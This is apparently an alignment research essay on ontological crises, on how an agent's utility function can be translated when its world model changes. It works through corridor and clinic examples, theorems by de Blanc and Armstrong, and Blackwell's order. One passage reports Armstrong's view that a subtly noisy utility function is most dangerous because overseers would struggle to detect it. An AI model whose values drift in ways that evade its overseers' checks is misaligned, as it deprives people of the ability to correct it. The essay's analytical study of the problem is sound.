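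De Blanc lists several limits. Both models must have the same actions and observations, and the search is too slow for large models. He also leaves open what to do if the models divide time into steps of different lengths.

As with the ball under the cups, structure alone may not be enough to choose the right map. Evidence that changes a model usually also contains information about how the old states relate to the new ones. If builders knocked down the right-hand wall and added a cell, the old right end is now the fourth cell, and the staff may want the agent to stay there. If the agent had miscounted the cells, it should go to the new end. De Blanc mentions the fourth cell, one step from the end, as a less plausible answer, but the matrices are the same in both cases.

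Another objection is that copied utilities can rise in steps where people would want a slope. If four cells worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 each split into left and right halves, copying gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, and the agent has no reason to cross from one half of a cell to the other. A stochastic map can smooth this out, as it did for the middle cell. The agent could also choose the smoothest function that keeps the old averages, which here rises evenly from −0.25 to 3.25, but it would need to know which states are neighbours.

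### No verdict on the values

Neither model in the corridor example refines the other, so the requirement of monotonicity along refinements doesn't apply. The agent has neither met it nor broken it.

The corridor agent's best plan is still to keep moving right, even though its old and new models are incomparable. A checker could easily mistake that incomparability for evidence that the agent's values were lost. The earlier clinic agent did lose its only reason to relieve pain when it replaced a model of which patients are in pain with a model of which ward they are in. Those models are also incomparable, so an order can't distinguish the two cases.

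### How a detour damages a goal

Suppose a clinic has three equally common kinds of patient:

- $a$: under 65 and able to walk
- $b$: over 65 and able to walk
- $c$: over 65 and unable to walk

The mobility model, ab|c, records only whether a patient can walk, and the age model, a|bc, records only whether a patient is over 65. The staff assign a value of 1 to a patient who can walk and 0 to one who can't.

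If the agent goes straight from the mobility model to the full model, a|b|c, it can copy these utilities and get 1, 1 and 0. If it adopts the age model first, the under-65 state gets 1 because everyone in it can walk. Half of the patients over 65 can walk, so averaging gives their state 0.5. When the agent then adopts the full model, it copies the 0.5 to both $b$ and $c$.

| Patient | Straight to the full model | Through the age model, averages | Through the age model, bounds |
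|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 1 | exactly 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0.5 | between 0 and 1 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0.5 | between 0 and 1 |

After the detour, the agent sees no point in helping an older patient walk again. It also prefers younger walkers to older ones, a preference the staff never had. A checker who looks only at the last step will find a pure refinement that passes the exact test. Comparing the average utility of all patients doesn't reveal the change either, since it is 2/3 on both routes.

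Switching back and forth makes it worse. If the agent returns from the age model to the mobility model, patients who can walk get 0.75 and those who can't get 0.5. Each round trip divides the gap between them by four, so after five trips the gap is below 0.001 and the agent is almost indifferent to everything.

Bounds are safer than averages because the true utilities always lie within them, but they become useless even faster. After a single round trip, the bounds for every patient are 0 and 1, while the averages still rank walking above not walking.

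Small distortions like these may be the worst kind. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* reproduces Armstrong's ranking of what an ontological crisis could do to an AI's utility function. He rated a function that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added as the most dangerous, because people would find the change hard to detect. He saw no danger in an AI that could no longer understand the world at all.

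The agent can avoid the lasting damage by keeping the original utility function and the model it belongs to. While it has only the age model, it can't do better than 0.5 for older patients. Once it has the full model, it should discard the 0.5 and translate the original function again from the mobility model. The agent can use a utility function that has passed through an incomparable model in the meantime, but should never use it as the source for the next translation.

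### Combining the two models

If both models can be right, the agent can look for a common refinement. This is simple when the two models divide the same set of states, because the states of the coarsest common refinement are then the overlaps between their blocks. For example, the overlaps of ab|c and a|bc are $a$, $b$ and $c$.

Each model's utilities carry over to the common refinement exactly, and the bounds can get tighter. If the staff value patients who can walk at 6 to 10 and patients over 65 at 0 to 8, then a patient over 65 who can walk must be worth 6 to 8. If the two ranges didn't overlap, at least one of the judgements would have to be wrong.

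The lattice of abstractions also combines any two simplifications, but the result may be weaker than a refinement of the models. The sets that the age model or the mobility model can express, together with their overlaps, make up seven of the eight subsets of $a$, $b$ and $c$. The full model can also express the eighth, "$a$ or $c$".

Both constructions assume that the detailed description is already available. Armstrong's underlying-model theorem, from *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* (2021), shows how to build one from the two models and a relation between their states. If the relation is Q-preserving, there is a model with the features of both that reproduces the probabilities of each. Its states are the pairs of states, one from each model, that the relation matches. The Q-preserving condition ensures that each state's probability can be divided among its pairs so that the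 shares add up to the correct total for every state in both models.

There may be several ways to divide it, however. Suppose the clinic knows that two-thirds of its patients can walk and one-third are under 65, but now any combination is possible. Let $t$ be the share who are under 65 and can walk, which may be anything from 0 to 1/3. Averaging then gives patients under 65 a utility of $3t$ and those over 65 a utility of $1 - 1.5t$:

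| $t$ | Under 65 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2/9 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three values of $t$ fit both models perfectly, but the agent favours older patients, neither group or younger patients depending on $t$. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a category theorist's critique, traces this ambiguity to the relation, which records only which pairs are possible. It suggests recording the joint probabilities instead. That would determine the averages, and the clinic could find $t$ by counting patients. But the critique concludes that nobody has yet identified the right class of maps between such models.

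Armstrong's second version of the theorem covers models that disagree, and requires only that the relation be Q-birelational. For a relation $r$ of length $L(r)$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, it gives an underlying model that differs from the old probabilities by $\alpha L(r)$ and from the new ones by $(1-\alpha)L(r)$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ treats the old model as correct, $\alpha = 1$ treats the new one as correct, and values in between split the error between the two.

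In the corridor example, we can match the ends with the ends and the inner cells with the inner cells. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, each end has probability 0.25 in the old model and 0.2 in the new one, and the inner cells together have probability 0.5 in the old model and 0.6 in the new one. The length is therefore $0.05 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.2$, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the underlying model differs from each model by 0.1. The corridors can have an underlying model without a common refinement because Armstrong's conditions ignore actions, and so ignore whether crossing takes three moves or four.

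Armstrong proposes $L$ as a measure of how severe an ontological crisis is in practice. He points out that $L$ may be low merely because the situations in which the models differ are improbable. It also does not measure how differently the two models describe the world.

As with the corridors, neither Newtonian nor relativistic mechanics refines the other. Suppose a ship leaves a station at 0.6 times the speed of light and fires a probe straight ahead at the same speed relative to itself. The probe's speed relative to the station is 1.2 times the speed of light by Newton's rule and 0.88 times by Einstein's, and no more detailed theory could agree with both. The lattice of abstractions can't be used here because it needs one detailed description that both theories simplify. An agent could treat relativity as the detailed description, but then the map from relativity to Newtonian mechanics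 is inexact and someone has to measure the error.

The Tartu thesis puts such cases at the hard end of a scale, where the models are incommensurable. The easiest changes of granularity have bridge laws, which link a term in one theory to a term in the other, as physicists link heat to the motion of molecules. A refinement map links states in the same way. Cases of multiple realizability, where one category corresponds to many at another level, are harder. For example, pain may correspond to different physical states in a human and a chimpanzee.

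### Keeping only what both models distinguish

The agent can also move in the other direction, to a common coarsening. If two models divide the same set of states into blocks, the agent merges any blocks that overlap and repeats this until none do. Both models refine the result, so the agent can copy any utility function defined on it exactly to each model.

This works well for the corridor. Both models distinguish the left end, the right end and the inside, and the agent's goal depends on nothing else. Copying 0, 0 and 1 from these three states to the five cells gives the same answer as de Blanc's algorithm, without any search. The three states fail the transition test, since moving right from "inside" only sometimes reaches the end. That doesn't matter, because they are used only to assign utilities, while the five-cell model makes the predictions.

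But a common coarsening can't express preferences between states it merges, such as a goal of standing in the second cell from the left. For the age and mobility models, it merges everything into one state, because $b$ overlaps a block in each. If two clinics sort their patients in incomparable ways but both separate the living from the dead, the goal of keeping patients alive survives, but the coarsening can't express a goal about pain. An agent should therefore ask the staff about pain. If it instead gives every merged state the same utility and acts on that, it will behave as though the staff had told it to be indifferent to pain.

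### Measuring distance through a shared domain

Program analysts often have to compare two analyses when neither is always more precise. Casso, Morales and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Abstract Distances in Logic Programs*, measured the difference in three steps:

1. Translate the result of each analysis into one common domain, which is detailed enough to express the property of interest.
2. Take the intersection of all the results, which keeps only the possibilities that every analysis allows.
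3. Measure how far each result lies from the intersection.

The intersection stands in for the truth, which no algorithm can compute for every program. Since each analysis is sound, the intersection is also sound, and it is at least as precise as any of them. It still includes any false possibility that all the analyses allow, so a distance of zero from it doesn't mean that an analysis is exact.

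They applied this to analyses of which variables in a program may share data. The results largely agreed with what they already knew, but a distance that compared only the final result for the whole program could not detect that one analysis was more precise than another. A distance that compared results throughout the program, with more weight near the start of the execution, detected the difference.

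Some of the distances they survey are designed for incomparable descriptions. If $x$ and $y$ are two sets of states, one distance is

$$d(x,y) = \text{size}(x \cup y) - \text{size}(x \cap y),$$

which is a metric if the sizes of $x$ and $y$ always add up to the sizes of their union and overlap. Probability meets this condition, and $d$ is then the probability that a state belongs to exactly one of the two sets.

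The clinic can use this to look for a substitute goal. The staff want patients to be in the set $\{a,b\}$, which the age model can't express. The nearest sets it can express are $\{a\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$, both at a distance of 1/3, while $\{b,c\}$ is at 2/3. An agent that adopts $\{a\}$ ignores older patients who can walk, and one that adopts $\{a,b,c\}$ is satisfied with patients who can't walk. The distance rules out $\{b,c\}$, but the staff have to decide which of the other two errors is more acceptable.

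This procedure also needs a shared domain, but that domain only has to express the property being checked. For the corridor, the three states that both models distinguish are enough to compare goals about its ends.

### The precedent from statistics

Statisticians have studied a similar problem since the 1950s. They use "experiment" to mean any source of signals whose probabilities depend on the true state, such as a blood test. A coarse model is an experiment in this sense, because the agent learns from it only which block the true state is in.

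A theorem by David Blackwell says when one experiment is better than another for everyone. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, state it as an equivalence between two conditions:

- Every decision-maker does at least as well with experiment $p$ as with experiment $q$, whatever their utility function and prior probabilities.
- $q$ is a garbling of $p$, which means that someone with a signal from $p$ can produce a signal with the same probabilities as $q$ by adding noise.

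The second condition implies the first because anyone who has $p$ can imitate $q$ and then do whatever they would have done with $q$. The converse is much harder to prove.

For models that divide the same states into blocks, Blackwell's order is the refinement order. The mobility model gives the same signal for $a$ and $b$, so it cannot imitate the age model, which separates them. By Blackwell's theorem, some decision-maker therefore does better with the age model. By the same argument with the models swapped, another does better with the mobility model.

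Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, uses the same two partitions as an example. A decision-maker who gets 1 for correctly reporting whether the state is $c$ earns 1 with the mobility model and 2/3 with the age model. If the question is whether the state is $a$, the figures are reversed.

Incomparability is the normal case. Banerjee, Olbrich and colleagues (2018), in *Unique Informations and Deficiencies*, remark that most pairs of information sources are incomparable in Blackwell's order. Le Cam's deficiency says how much this matters. Let $K$ stand for a way of adding noise to the signals from $p$, and TV for total variation. The deficiency of $p$ relative to $q$ is

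$$\delta(p,q) = \min_K \max_s \mathrm{TV}\big(K p(\cdot \mid s),\ q(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

the error that remains, in the worst state, after the best attempt to imitate $q$ with $p$. It also equals the most that any decision-maker with utilities between 0 and 1 can lose by having $p$ instead of $q$.

To imitate the age model with the mobility model, the agent has to guess whether each patient who can walk is under 65. If it guesses "under 65" with probability $k$, its error is $1-k$ for $a$ and $k$ for $b$, so its lowest possible worst-case error is 0.5. The deficiency in the other direction is also 0.5. The full model has a deficiency of 0 relative to each of these models, and each has a deficiency of 0.5 relative to the full model.

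Other incomparable pairs are much closer. Suppose one test misses 10% of severe cases and never raises a false alarm, while another detects every severe case but raises a false alarm for 10% of mild ones. Neither test's results can reproduce the other's exactly, but the deficiency is only about 0.08 in each direction. Someone choosing between these tests would lose little by picking the wrong one, whereas the wrong choice between the age and mobility models could lose them half of everything at stake.

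Banerjee and colleagues define a version of the deficiency that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a fixed prior. This version also limits the loss. A deficiency of 0.01 bits increases the loss in any decision by at most about 6% of the largest possible loss. De Blanc's total uses the same divergence but has no such guarantee.

### Ranking incomparable models for one goal

Blackwell's order ranks one experiment above another only if it is better for every utility function. A clinic usually has only one utility function in mind, and it can always compare the tests' expected utilities under that function. Rauh and colleagues give an example that fits the two tests. Half of the patients are severe cases, and the right treatment has utility 2 for a severe case and 1 for a mild one. The test that misses severe cases then has expected utility $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.4$,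 and the one with false alarms has $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 1.45$. The ranking would reverse if the right treatment had utility 2 for mild cases and 1 for severe ones.

The same holds for incomparable world models, as long as the utility function applies to states that both models describe. If the staff care only about whether patients can walk, the mobility model serves their goal better, and the agent has a good reason not to switch to the age model.

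The agent could also keep both models and consult whichever suits the decision. Wang proves that a pair of sources used in this way is at least as good as a third in every decision exactly when some fixed lottery between the two can imitate the third, provided the decision-maker knows which source the lottery picked. Choosing between the age and mobility models can't match the full model. If the task is to name the patient's exact kind, the agent scores 2/3 with either model and 1 with the full model, so it has to combine the information from both to score 1.

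A clinic that doesn't know its exact utility function may still know what type of function it is. For instance, the staff may be sure that stronger treatment becomes more attractive as illness becomes more severe. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) explains that the Lehmann order ranks more pairs of experiments than Blackwell's order because it compares them only on decisions of this kind. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) also ranks more pairs, by considering a decision-maker who sees the distribution of signals for a whole population and prepares for the worst case consistent with it. One experiment is then at least as good as another if any two populations that look alike under the first also look alike under the second. By this standard the two tests tie, because either one reveals how many patients are severe cases. The age and mobility models remain incomparable under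 both orders.

A ranking for one goal may not hold after the model is refined. Rauh and colleagues show this with an example that could describe a clinic where 3/8 of the patients are healthy, 3/8 are mildly ill and 1/4 are severely ill. A pill helps only mild cases, an operation helps only severe ones, and each success is worth 1. The clinic has two tests that both clear two-thirds of the patients who aren't severely ill and none who are, so the tests are identical in a coarse model that merges "healthy" with "mildly ill". In the fine model, test A clears two-thirds of the healthy patients and two-thirds of the mild cases, while test B clears all the healthy patients and only a third of the mild cases. Giving the pill to cleared patients and operating on the rest yields an average of 0.5 per patient with test A. The best use of test B yields 0.375.

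An agent that has no utilities yet for its new states can still rank the models by its old utility function if a common refinement or coarsening carries that function to both. In the corridor, the common coarsening does this, and the models tie because both recommend moving right. But the agent must not use a function that has been through a detour. In the clinic, the detour leaves utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which depend only on age, so the agent would conclude that the age model had served its goal perfectly.
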